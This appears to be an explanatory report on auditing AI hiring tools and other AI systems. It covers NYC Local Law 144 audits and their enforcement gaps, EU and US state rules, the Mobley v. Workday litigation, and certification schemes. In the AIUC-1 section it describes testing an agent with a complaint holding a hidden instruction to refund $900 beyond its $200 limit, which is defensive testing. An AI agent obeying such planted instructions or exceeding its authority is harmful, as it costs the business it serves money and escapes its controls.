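Another 16 per cent of the reports used test data, which the rule permits when there are too few real records. In some cases an auditor had created applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python. If every group's scores are randomly generated in the same way, a large enough sample will give every group a ratio close to 1.0, whatever the real tool does. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. The rule requires an explanation of how the auditor obtained test data, but not evidence that the data resemble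 real applicants' data.

### How much the missing people matter

In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

The city's own example of a résumé screener shows how much this could matter. The tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. A note adds that it also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected all of them, the Black selection rate would be 170 ÷ 640, or 0.27, and the ratio would be 0.51. If the 250 had the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 of them would be Black. Rejecting those 38 would bring the ratio down to 0.77. (Both figures leave the white selection rate unchanged.)

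Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for the real audits:

| Assumption about people of unknown race or sex | Lowest ratio for Black applicants in the city's example | Share of ratios in real audits that could be below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to the group in question | 0.51 | 70% |
| They have the same mix as the people whose group is known | 0.77 | 28% |

The 70 per cent figure is close to a worst case, but Gerchick and colleagues also doubt the milder assumption, because people who withhold their race may differ from people who state it. Neither figure estimates how many tools really fall below the threshold, but they show that a published ratio of 0.84 can be weak evidence when hundreds of people are missing from the calculation.

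Other gaps are harder to excuse. The date the employer first used the tool was missing from 86 per cent of the audits, although the law requires it. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job for 62 per cent. They found a 2024 follow-up report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using their tools, which would end the duty to repeat the audit. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Some employers posted the new report at the old web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

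### The State Comptroller checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

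*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the 17 problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and would probably benefit from stricter enforcement. The problems are not confirmed violations, and one company may account for several of them. But the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had made of employers with published audits, so the city's check covered employers that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had published no audit.

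The city had a formal workbook for investigations and a technology office it could consult, but used neither when judging the 32 companies. It mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, 75 per cent of them never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But applicants seldom know that a tool has rejected them, let alone whether its audit meets the rules, so receiving few complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying.

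The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of its technology office, and checks on whether employers repeat their audits every year. It also agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that the law gave the city no power to go looking for violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller thinks the law allows this but the city rarely does it.

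### What changed in 2026

The department has become more aggressive in general. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, the department has more money and staff and a new division for research and data analysis. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In an autumn speech, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

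It is less clear how far this has affected Local Law 144. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still referred readers to the 2021 text and the existing rule, and invited them to file complaints. A legal bulletin from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) that month still presented the Comptroller's audit as the development under the law that employers should know about. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change the duties of private employers.

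### Is output testing to blame?

If the law had required auditors to inspect training data instead, most of these problems would remain. Employers could still decide that the law did not cover them or keep a bad report private, and the city would still wait for complaints. Training data from the vendor would not show how one employer's applicants fared, or reveal the race of people who did not state it. The audits with random scores did not test the tool's outputs, so they are evidence of weak rules on data, not of a flaw in output testing.

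For tools that score candidates, the law measures the share of each group that scores above the median, which is a badly chosen output test. The first draft of the rules compared groups' average scores instead. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who work for Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits, argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that neither measure can reliably detect bias. Comparing groups at the cut-offs employers actually use would be a better output test.

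Some of the faults come from output testing itself, since an impact ratio cannot explain a gap or show whether the tool selects the right people. But the law, not the method, limits which groups are covered. It requires tests only for race and sex, though an auditor could also compare outputs by age or disability if the employer had the data. Gerchick and colleagues cite evidence from Groves and colleagues that industry lobbying helped keep such characteristics out of the law.

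Wright and colleagues and Gerchick and colleagues propose repairs for most of these problems:

| Problem | Where it comes from | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Scope | Cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the result |
| Audits are hard to find and old ones disappear | Publication rules | Keep all audits in one public register, in a standard format with the tool's version number |
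| Pooled records hide an employer's own results | Data rules | Explain where the records came from and what cut-offs employers used |
| Many applicants' race or sex is unknown | Data | Report how the tool treated these people and how far they could move each ratio |
| The median hides gaps elsewhere | Choice of measure | Compare groups across the whole range of scores |
| A ratio does not explain a gap | Output testing itself | Give auditors wider access to the system |
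| Employers expect no penalty | Enforcement | Make employers register an audit before they use a tool, and penalise those that don't |

The public register seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. It would take little work compared with the hundreds of hours that researchers spent searching, and it would let the city see at once which audits were out of date. A broader definition of the tools would probably lead to more audits, but it would also cover employers for whom a score is a minor factor. Gerchick and colleagues concede that many of their recommendations would be hard to carry out and that even all ten together would probably not be enough.

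None of these fixes removes the incentive to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio. They also note that employers who publish honestly have no safe harbour, or legal protection. Such protection would probably lead more employers to publish bad results, but if it were too broad, it could leave the applicants who were harmed without a remedy.

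Applicants would also need to know how they would fare without the tool, so Wright and colleagues want employers to publish results for the alternative process. Without those results, someone may avoid a tool with a ratio of 0.75 and end up with recruiters whose ratio is 0.60.

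## How does an audit help a company comply with the law?

New York City's law is unusual in making an audit compulsory. Under most laws that apply to AI in companies, an audit is optional but can still matter. It can have four legal roles, and a single audit may have several of them:

- **A duty in itself.** An employer subject to Local Law 144 breaks the law by using a hiring tool without an audit, even if the tool is perfectly fair.
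- **A way of showing conformity.** A company that wants to sell an AI-based medical device in the EU may first need an outside body to confirm that the device meets the legal requirements.
- **Evidence in a dispute.** If a rejected applicant sues, either side may rely on an audit of the tool.
- **A source of facts for a required risk assessment.** EU law will require a bank that scores borrowers with AI to assess the risks to their rights. An auditor's figures on how often the tool wrongly rejects people in each group can go into that assessment.

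### Who checks a high-risk system in the EU?

The heaviest duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products. The technical standards companies needed were late, and many countries had not set up supervisory authorities.

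Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, usually the vendor. Some systems also need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out these checks.

| System | Who assesses it |
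|---|---|
| A tool that screens job applicants or scores borrowers | The provider alone |
| A system that identifies people at a distance from their faces | A notified body, unless the provider has fully followed official EU standards and chooses to assess the system itself |
| AI in a medical device that already needs a notified body | The notified body, as part of its assessment of the device |
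| AI in a product whose safety law lets the manufacturer do the assessment | The manufacturer, if it has followed official standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements |

Under the EU AI Act, most employers and banks will buy tools that only the provider has assessed. The provider reviews its own technical documents and quality controls, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. The mark on a résumé screener will therefore not mean that an outsider has tested it. A provider can still commission an audit to find faults before it signs, but the Act gives it no formal credit for doing so.

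Some tools may be exempt from the high-risk rules for years. A system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 will have to comply only once its provider significantly changes its design. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a vendor has a reason to release a product early and then change it as little as possible. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An auditor would need the vendor's version records to tell whether a tool still qualifies for the exemption.

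### What the EU will require of deployers

A company that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months and make sure the data it enters are relevant and representative. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and must tell job applicants when the system is used to help make decisions about them.

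None of these duties requires an outside audit, but an audit is one way to monitor a system. An employer that checks its selection rates every quarter could notice a problem that the vendor's assessment missed, because the vendor did that assessment before the employer chose its settings.

Banks that use an AI system to score borrowers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using it. The assessment covers who will be affected, what harm they might suffer and what the bank will do if that harm occurs. Public bodies must do this for most high-risk systems, but ordinary private employers don't have to. Many employers will still need a data protection impact assessment under existing privacy law. The amended Act lets a deployer that needs both assessments reuse parts of one in the other.

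A deployer can also become a provider. A retailer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, for example, takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The chatbot's original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly prohibited customers from turning its product into a high-risk system. A company should check the vendor's terms first.

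### Why output tests do not satisfy the data rules

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to be relevant to the system's purpose, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases.

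An auditor can't check all this from outputs. Models A and B in the earlier example learned from the same data, but only A disadvantaged women. B would pass an output test and A would fail it, but both breach Article 10 if the provider never examined those data for bias, and both might satisfy the data rules if the provider handled the data properly. The auditor therefore needs records of where the data came from, who labelled them and what bias checks the provider made, and probably a sample of the data too. Output tests are still necessary, because other articles require the system to be accurate and robust.

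It is less clear how Article 10 applies to a vendor that trains no model and only writes instructions for a rented one. That vendor would depend on the model's developer for information. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will supply, and it adds fines for breaking this rule. The agreement only has to cover what the vendor needs to comply, so it would not necessarily give an auditor access to the whole training dataset.

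Testing for racial bias is also difficult because EU privacy law restricts the use of data about ethnic origin, health, religion and some other characteristics. Since July, the Act has allowed any provider or deployer to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where other data, including artificial data, would not work. The provider or deployer must then delete the data, and must not let "other parties" access them.

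Read literally, this last condition keeps an outside auditor from seeing the applicants' ethnic data. The vendor could do the calculations and hand over only the totals, but the auditor would then have to trust the vendor's arithmetic and records. A paired test with invented applicants avoids the problem, as does comparing men with women, since sex is not in the restricted category.

### Colorado, California and Illinois

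US states have taken different approaches, and none of these three requires an employer to have a hiring tool audited by an outsider.

| Law | When it applies | Treatment of outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | From 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it | Ignores them |
| California's employment regulations on automated decisions | Since 1 October 2025 | Reward testing for bias, whoever does it |
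| California's privacy regulations on automated decisions | In force since 1 January 2026; duties to notify people and let them opt out apply from 1 January 2027 | Require a risk assessment, to which an audit can contribute |
| Illinois's House Bill 3773 | Since 1 January 2026 | Ignores them |

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was much stricter than the law that replaced it. It would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. The state dropped both duties before the act took effect, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. A pending legal challenge by xAI could delay the replacement too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

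The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) relies on notices and records instead. An employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated tool. If the employer rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the tool's part in the decision. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name and version number, correct false personal data and request a review by a person with the power to change the decision. The employer has to offer that review only where it is "commercially reasonable".

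Colorado's definition of a covered tool is broader than New York's. It includes any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result, so an employer that gives a tool's score 30 per cent of the weight could fall outside New York's law but not Colorado's. Developers must describe the types of data they trained on and the tool's known limitations. Developers and deployers must keep records for three years. Colorado's law does not require an audit, but these records will help anyone who later audits the tool.

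Enforcement may be limited. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for this, which covers less than half of one employee's time. In most cases, a company will have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, objects that the law exempts many industries and does not let individuals sue under it.

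Applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and complying with the new law is no defence. A court would divide the fault between the developer and the deployer. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, with an exception for developers whose customers use a tool in unintended ways.

California's employment regulations give companies the clearest reason to test their AI systems for bias. In a discrimination case, a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, the results, and the employer's response. A lack of testing can count against the employer. The regulations do not require an independent tester, but the quality of a test would probably be easier to defend if an outsider had done it. Employers must also keep data from automated tools for four years.

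The state's privacy regulations apply to larger businesses that let technology replace, or largely replace, human judgement in important decisions such as hiring. These businesses must assess the risks, and vendors must give their customers the facts they need to do so. The deadline for assessing systems already in use when the rules took effect is the end of 2027. Applicants can generally opt out of the automated decision. An employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess people's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception would need evidence that the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate, and testing the tool's outputs is the obvious way to get it.

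Illinois bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Employers also must not use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, and must tell people that they use AI. An auditor can test for a discriminatory effect using the model's outputs, but would want a list of its inputs to check for postcodes. An older Illinois law comes closer to requiring a test of outputs. If an employer relies only on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to interview in person, it must report to the state the race and ethnicity of the applicants it accepts and rejects, and the state checks the data for signs of bias.

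### Audits of the most powerful models

Illinois Senate Bill 315, passed in 2026, requires the few companies that develop the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California passed laws to set standards for auditors and create a public register of them, and Virginia ordered a study of how to license them. The coalition says unregistered people and firms will not be allowed to offer AI audits in California, which could also affect auditors of hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (September 2026) surveyed state and federal bills. Congress had not passed any of the main federal proposals by early December.

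### Liability for outcomes

An employer can follow every rule about notices and audits and still lose a discrimination case. US law forbids deliberate discrimination, known as disparate treatment, and also some practices that harm one group more than another without anyone intending it, known as disparate impact. A disparate impact claim over race or sex has up to three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice, such as a screening tool, causes a substantial gap between groups.
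2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with a smaller gap, and that the employer refused to adopt.

Output tests are central to the first step and also matter at the third. If a vendor had trained both model A and the equally accurate model B but sold A, a lawyer would point to B as the alternative.

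The federal government has largely stopped bringing such claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law. Even before then, the EEOC had never brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). But a presidential order doesn't change the statutes, so applicants can still sue.

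The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to manage hiring, and was rejected every time. He sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday answered that it was not an employer. The court let the claims proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains. Vendors, as well as the employers that use their software, may therefore have to defend it in court.

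In May 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim as a group. The court said the "critical issue" was whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on them, and that one body of evidence could settle this for everyone.

Workday later argued that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have agreed in other cases. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had ruled that California law can apply to what Workday does in California, even if the applicants live elsewhere. Workday is based in the state, so its record of testing could matter in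 claims by applicants across the country.

The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue together. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider classes that could include millions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three features at issue, trained them on different data and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

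Workday has a reasonable technical point, since pooled figures can mislead when employers set different cut-offs. But if many employers received scores from the same model, an expert could compare the scores before any employer applied a cut-off. This would test what Workday supplied, but it would not show how many people lost a job because of it, a question the judge may consider too important to leave to individual cases.

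### When an audit helps a defendant

An audit helps an employer most when it covers the version of the tool, the jobs and the period at issue in the lawsuit. If the audit found no meaningful gap in a large enough sample, it weakens the applicant's case at the first step. If it found a gap but also good evidence that the scores predict job performance, it helps the employer at the second step. An audit of records pooled across employers is of little use to any one of them.

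A bad audit result gives the applicant figures for the first step of a case and shows that the company knew about the problem. If an employer keeps using a tool after an auditor reports that it rejects older people at twice the usual rate, the applicant's lawyer will argue that the employer broke the law wilfully. A finding of wilfulness can double the award of lost pay in an age case. The employer is in a much better position if it changed the tool within weeks of the audit and tested it again. California's regulations expressly take that response into account.

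A company that avoids audits can still face evidence of discrimination, because the tool's logs and the applicants' records usually still exist and an expert for the other side can calculate the selection rates from them. In the EU, secrecy can also shift the burden of proof to the employer. In a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, the EU's highest court held that if workers could not understand a pay system and women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. A rejected applicant could try a similar argument against an unexplained score.

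### What lawyers can keep private

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from the other side in a lawsuit. In *Mobley*, the applicants asked for Workday's bias-testing data, code and results, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused on 29 May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that she gave three reasons: Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were done for legal advice rather than for business, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Judge Lin upheld the decision in June.

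The applicants had argued that Workday gave up its privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". They also pointed out that the company had shown some test data to an outside auditor. They did not get the data. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside court was not enough to lose the privilege.

Privilege protects the lawyers' choices about what to compile and how to analyse it, but not the underlying applicant records. Those records were still hard to get in this case, because under Workday's contract its customers own them (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Beeler therefore would not order Workday to produce them, but some of the customers had told the applicants to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work out a solution.

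Workday had to produce reports on its own workforce and its compliance as a federal contractor. It uses the same tools for its own hiring, so Beeler found the reports relevant to whether the company knew of possible disparities. The reports may be weak evidence of what the tools did, because a count of employees by race does not show who applied and was rejected.

The ruling affects how companies will write up their tests. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a law firm that mainly represents employers, advises companies to have lawyers choose the data and methods from the start and to keep these tests separate from any that a law requires. It also warns that a company may have to hand over the underlying data if it uses favourable results to defend itself in court. This limits the value of secret tests in California, where an employer can't get credit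 for testing under the state's regulations while refusing to show what it tested.

A company may look harder for bias if legal privilege keeps the findings from immediately becoming evidence against it. But Workday restricted its results to people who needed them to give legal advice, and a company that does the same may keep the details from the engineers who could repair the tool. A company could also use private tests to choose which products to submit to a public audit.

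The ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind other judges. Routine testing would be harder to keep confidential, particularly if the company would have done it anyway to satisfy a law or a customer. A bias audit that New York requires an employer to summarise on its website is not confidential, though a lawyer's separate advice about it may be.

### One employer, two legal systems

Suppose the furniture retailer buys a résumé screener from an American vendor and uses it to hire customer service staff in Dublin and Los Angeles. It commissions an audit of a year's records:

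| Office | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 300 of 500 | 290 of 500 | 0.97 |
| Los Angeles | 200 of 500 | 110 of 500 | 0.55 |
| Both pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.80 |

The pooled ratio just satisfies the four-fifths rule, but a court in California would look at the jobs in California. The gap there is very unlikely to be due to chance (z ≈ 6.2), while the gap in Dublin could easily be (z ≈ 0.6). An auditor should therefore report each office separately, even if the client asked for one figure.

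The output test result is a serious warning for the retailer about Los Angeles, but it doesn't show why the offices differ. The Los Angeles managers may have chosen a stricter cut-off or given more weight to unbroken employment, which the retailer can check in its own settings. If the cause is in the model, the retailer will need the vendor's help.

The retailer's lawyers would have to answer many other questions, assuming the EU rules start on schedule:

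| Legal question | What output tests contribute | What documents and records contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool select women at a lower rate in Los Angeles? | The answer, if the records are complete | Proof of which version and settings produced the results |
| Does a woman's name lower the score? | A paired test can show this | Little |
| Do the scores predict who will do the job well? | Scores to compare with later performance | An analysis of the job and records of how employees performed |
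| Was there an equally good tool with a smaller gap? | A comparison of the alternatives | Evidence that the retailer knew of them and why it refused them |
| Did anyone know about the gap or intend it? | Little | Earlier test results, messages and testimony |
| Did the vendor meet the EU's data rules? | Clues about where to look | Records of the data's origin, labelling and bias checks, with a sample of the data |
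| Is the tool exempt because it was on the EU market before December 2027? | Nothing | The date of the first sale and a history of design changes |
| Did applicants receive the required notices? | Nothing | Copies of the notices and the dates they went out |
| Can staff really overrule the tool? | How often they did so | Their training, instructions and authority |
| Is the vendor or the retailer at fault? | Results under the vendor's default settings and the retailer's own | The contract, the vendor's instructions and a log of who changed the settings |

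The retailer should ask for most of these documents before it buys, while the vendor still wants the sale. The contract could require the vendor to supply its records on training data, give notice of updates and let an auditor chosen by the retailer test the tool. If the retailer later opened an office in Denver, it would also need the tool's version number from the vendor, because a rejected applicant could ask for it.

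The retailer should act on the bad result from Los Angeles before its lawyers finish investigating. It could suspend the tool there or have recruiters read every application while the lawyers direct a confidential investigation into the cause. If an applicant sues, the lawyers may be able to keep their analysis private, but the retailer will still have the records of the 500 men and 500 women.

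## What do AI certificates prove?

A vendor that won't share its test results or training records may offer a certificate instead. The certificate's value depends on what the certifying body examined. Some certificates cover how an organisation manages its AI, while others also involve product tests. A company can hold a certificate for good management even if its product gives harmful answers.

Suppose the furniture retailer's managers decide that its assistant may get up to 5 per cent of its answers about returns wrong. They check the rate every month, record complaints and make someone responsible for corrections. An auditor who examines how the retailer manages the assistant could find no fault with this. If the assistant answers 10,000 questions about returns a month, up to 500 of those answers could still be wrong. An output test would expose those errors, but it would not show whether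 anyone at the retailer would notice if the error rate doubled.

### ISO/IEC 42001: how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for an "AI management system", the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. It applies to organisations that develop AI, sell it or only use it. An organisation chooses what its certificate covers, which might be one product or the whole company. It must then assess the risks and the possible effects on people, decide which of the standard's controls it needs, and justify leaving out the rest.

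According to BriefGlance's *PwC Canada Launches ISO 42001 Certification to Define AI Trust*, the standard requires companies to check data sources for bias and test models for robustness. But it sets no minimum impact ratio or maximum error rate, so a hiring vendor could satisfy an auditor with a well-documented bias test that used a threshold the vendor chose itself.

The first audit has two stages. The auditor reviews the company's documents, then interviews staff and inspects records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. Sprinto's *ISO 42001 recertification*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, reports that auditors sample about 10 to 20 AI systems when a certificate comes up for renewal. They trace each one from end to end to check how the company monitors it, how people oversee it and what the company learned from incidents. They also review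 how the company handled changes such as a new language model. These checks go well beyond reading policies, but the auditor does not separately test the systems' outputs.

A sample can also miss the worst systems. If a large company has 200 AI systems, five of them badly monitored, and the auditor picks 15 at random, the chance of picking none of the five is:

(185 ÷ 200) × (184 ÷ 199) × (183 ÷ 198) × (182 ÷ 197) × (181 ÷ 196) ≈ 0.67

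An auditor who deliberately picks the riskiest systems should do better than this, provided the company's list of systems is complete.

The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year. According to Sprinto, a company has 90 days to fix a minor failure to meet the standard, while a major one delays renewal. A vendor could replace its language model several times between audits.

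The certificate still has some value, because a certified vendor should have version records, risk assessments and dated test results, which an auditor with black-box access cannot get from the product. An employer choosing a hiring tool could treat the certificate as a sign that these records exist and then ask to see them.

### ISO/IEC 42006: who checks the certifying bodies

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Private firms issue the certificates, and in most countries a national accreditation body checks whether those firms are competent and impartial. In the United States, that body is usually ANAB. It granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that received its own accreditation in May 2025.

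ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets the rules for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers of all kinds of management systems. Under that standard, a firm cannot certify a management system it designed for a client, and the people who carried out the audit cannot make the final decision on the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know and how to calculate the length of an audit.

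These rules should prevent the clearest cases of self-review, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a scale to rate who controls an auditor. A separate organisation paid by the client scores 2 out of 3, and accreditation alone would not raise that score. An audit under ISO/IEC 42006 also remains an audit of how the company manages AI, not a test of the AI system's outputs.

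A company can also buy a certificate from a firm with no accreditation. Customers should check who accredited the certifier and whether the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, since many firms are accredited for other standards, such as those for information security.

### SOC 2: controls at a service provider

Many software vendors offer a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. The American Institute of CPAs, the professional body for US accountants, writes the criteria, and only a licensed accounting firm can issue the report. The report always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately.

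A Type 1 report covers the design of the vendor's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or 12 months. For example, a vendor may require a manager to approve every change to a chatbot's instructions. The auditor picks 25 changes from the past year and looks for the approvals. If all 25 are there, the control worked, even if one of the approved changes led the chatbot to promise refunds that the retailer does not give.

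State of AI, an anonymous online guide, quotes the audit firm Linford & Co as advising in April 2026 that auditors "cannot provide reasonable assurance on the output of AI", only on the controls around it. On bias, the guide explains, the auditor checks whether the vendor ran a test but not whether the results were fair. Linford's statement is a fair description of what a SOC 2 report offers, but it is too strong for auditing in general, because auditors in New York do report selection rates calculated from outputs.

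The SOC 2 criteria may soon change. The AICPA opened a consultation on them in October 2026, as Umesh (2026) reported in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

### AIUC-1: controls and tests for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) described the company's goal as building the insurance, audits and certification that businesses need to use AI agents safely. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, applies to a particular agent and the controls around it.

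The July 2026 version has 51 requirements. Most concern policies, safeguards and records, but six call for tests by outsiders. The tests cover resistance to attacks, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's purpose, other risks specific to the customer, invented information and unsafe use of tools. The version explicitly requires all of these tests, except those of resistance to attacks, to be repeated at least every three months.

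AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an unauthorised refund. One set of evidence covers the controls: which payment tools the agent can use, how much it can spend and whether the system records each action. A second set comes from a separate test in which someone tries to make the agent exceed its authority. For the furniture retailer, the $200 refund limit would be the control, and a complaint with a hidden instruction to refund $900 would be a test. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplementary control.

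Auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls. AIUC runs the recurring technical tests, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February, and BSI also offers an audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). The certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide by Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI. Mindgard found no published procedure for when an agent fails a quarterly test. The client also gets a report of about 100 pages, according to the notes to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast interview with AIUC and Schellman.

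KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its products, aIQ Capture, had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. If it passed 900 tests, with 180 for each of five kinds of failure, the true rate of any one kind could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 180, or 1.7 per cent. That limit would apply only to situations like those tested, and attackers and ordinary users may create different ones. Customers also can't use the certificate to judge KPMG's other AI products.

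Some certificate holders are less careful about scope. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, announced that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in demanding work. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that a vendor's certificate does not show that a customer has set up the product properly. So the retailer would still need to test a certified assistant with its own policies and refund limits.

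AIUC-1 is a weak substitute for a discrimination audit. Its requirement on harmful outputs lists bias alongside angry responses and offensive content, and sets a timetable for testing but no acceptable failure rate. An agent that screens applicants could pass many tests for offensive language without anyone calculating how often it selects applicants from different groups.

The vendor also has considerable control over the scope of the audit. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. Zeltser advises customers to check exactly which version and set-up the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results. A vendor may be able to meet some of the requirements on safety and wider social harm with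 documents alone, so those requirements need particular attention.

### The AICPA and AIUC's joint offering

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

The two schemes already divide the work. A licensed accounting firm examines the company's general controls for the SOC 2 report. An AIUC-1 auditor examines the controls specific to the agent, while AIUC tests the agent and decides on the certificate. One firm may be able to do both audits if it has both qualifications. The quarterly retests cover the agent and do not reopen the SOC 2 examination.

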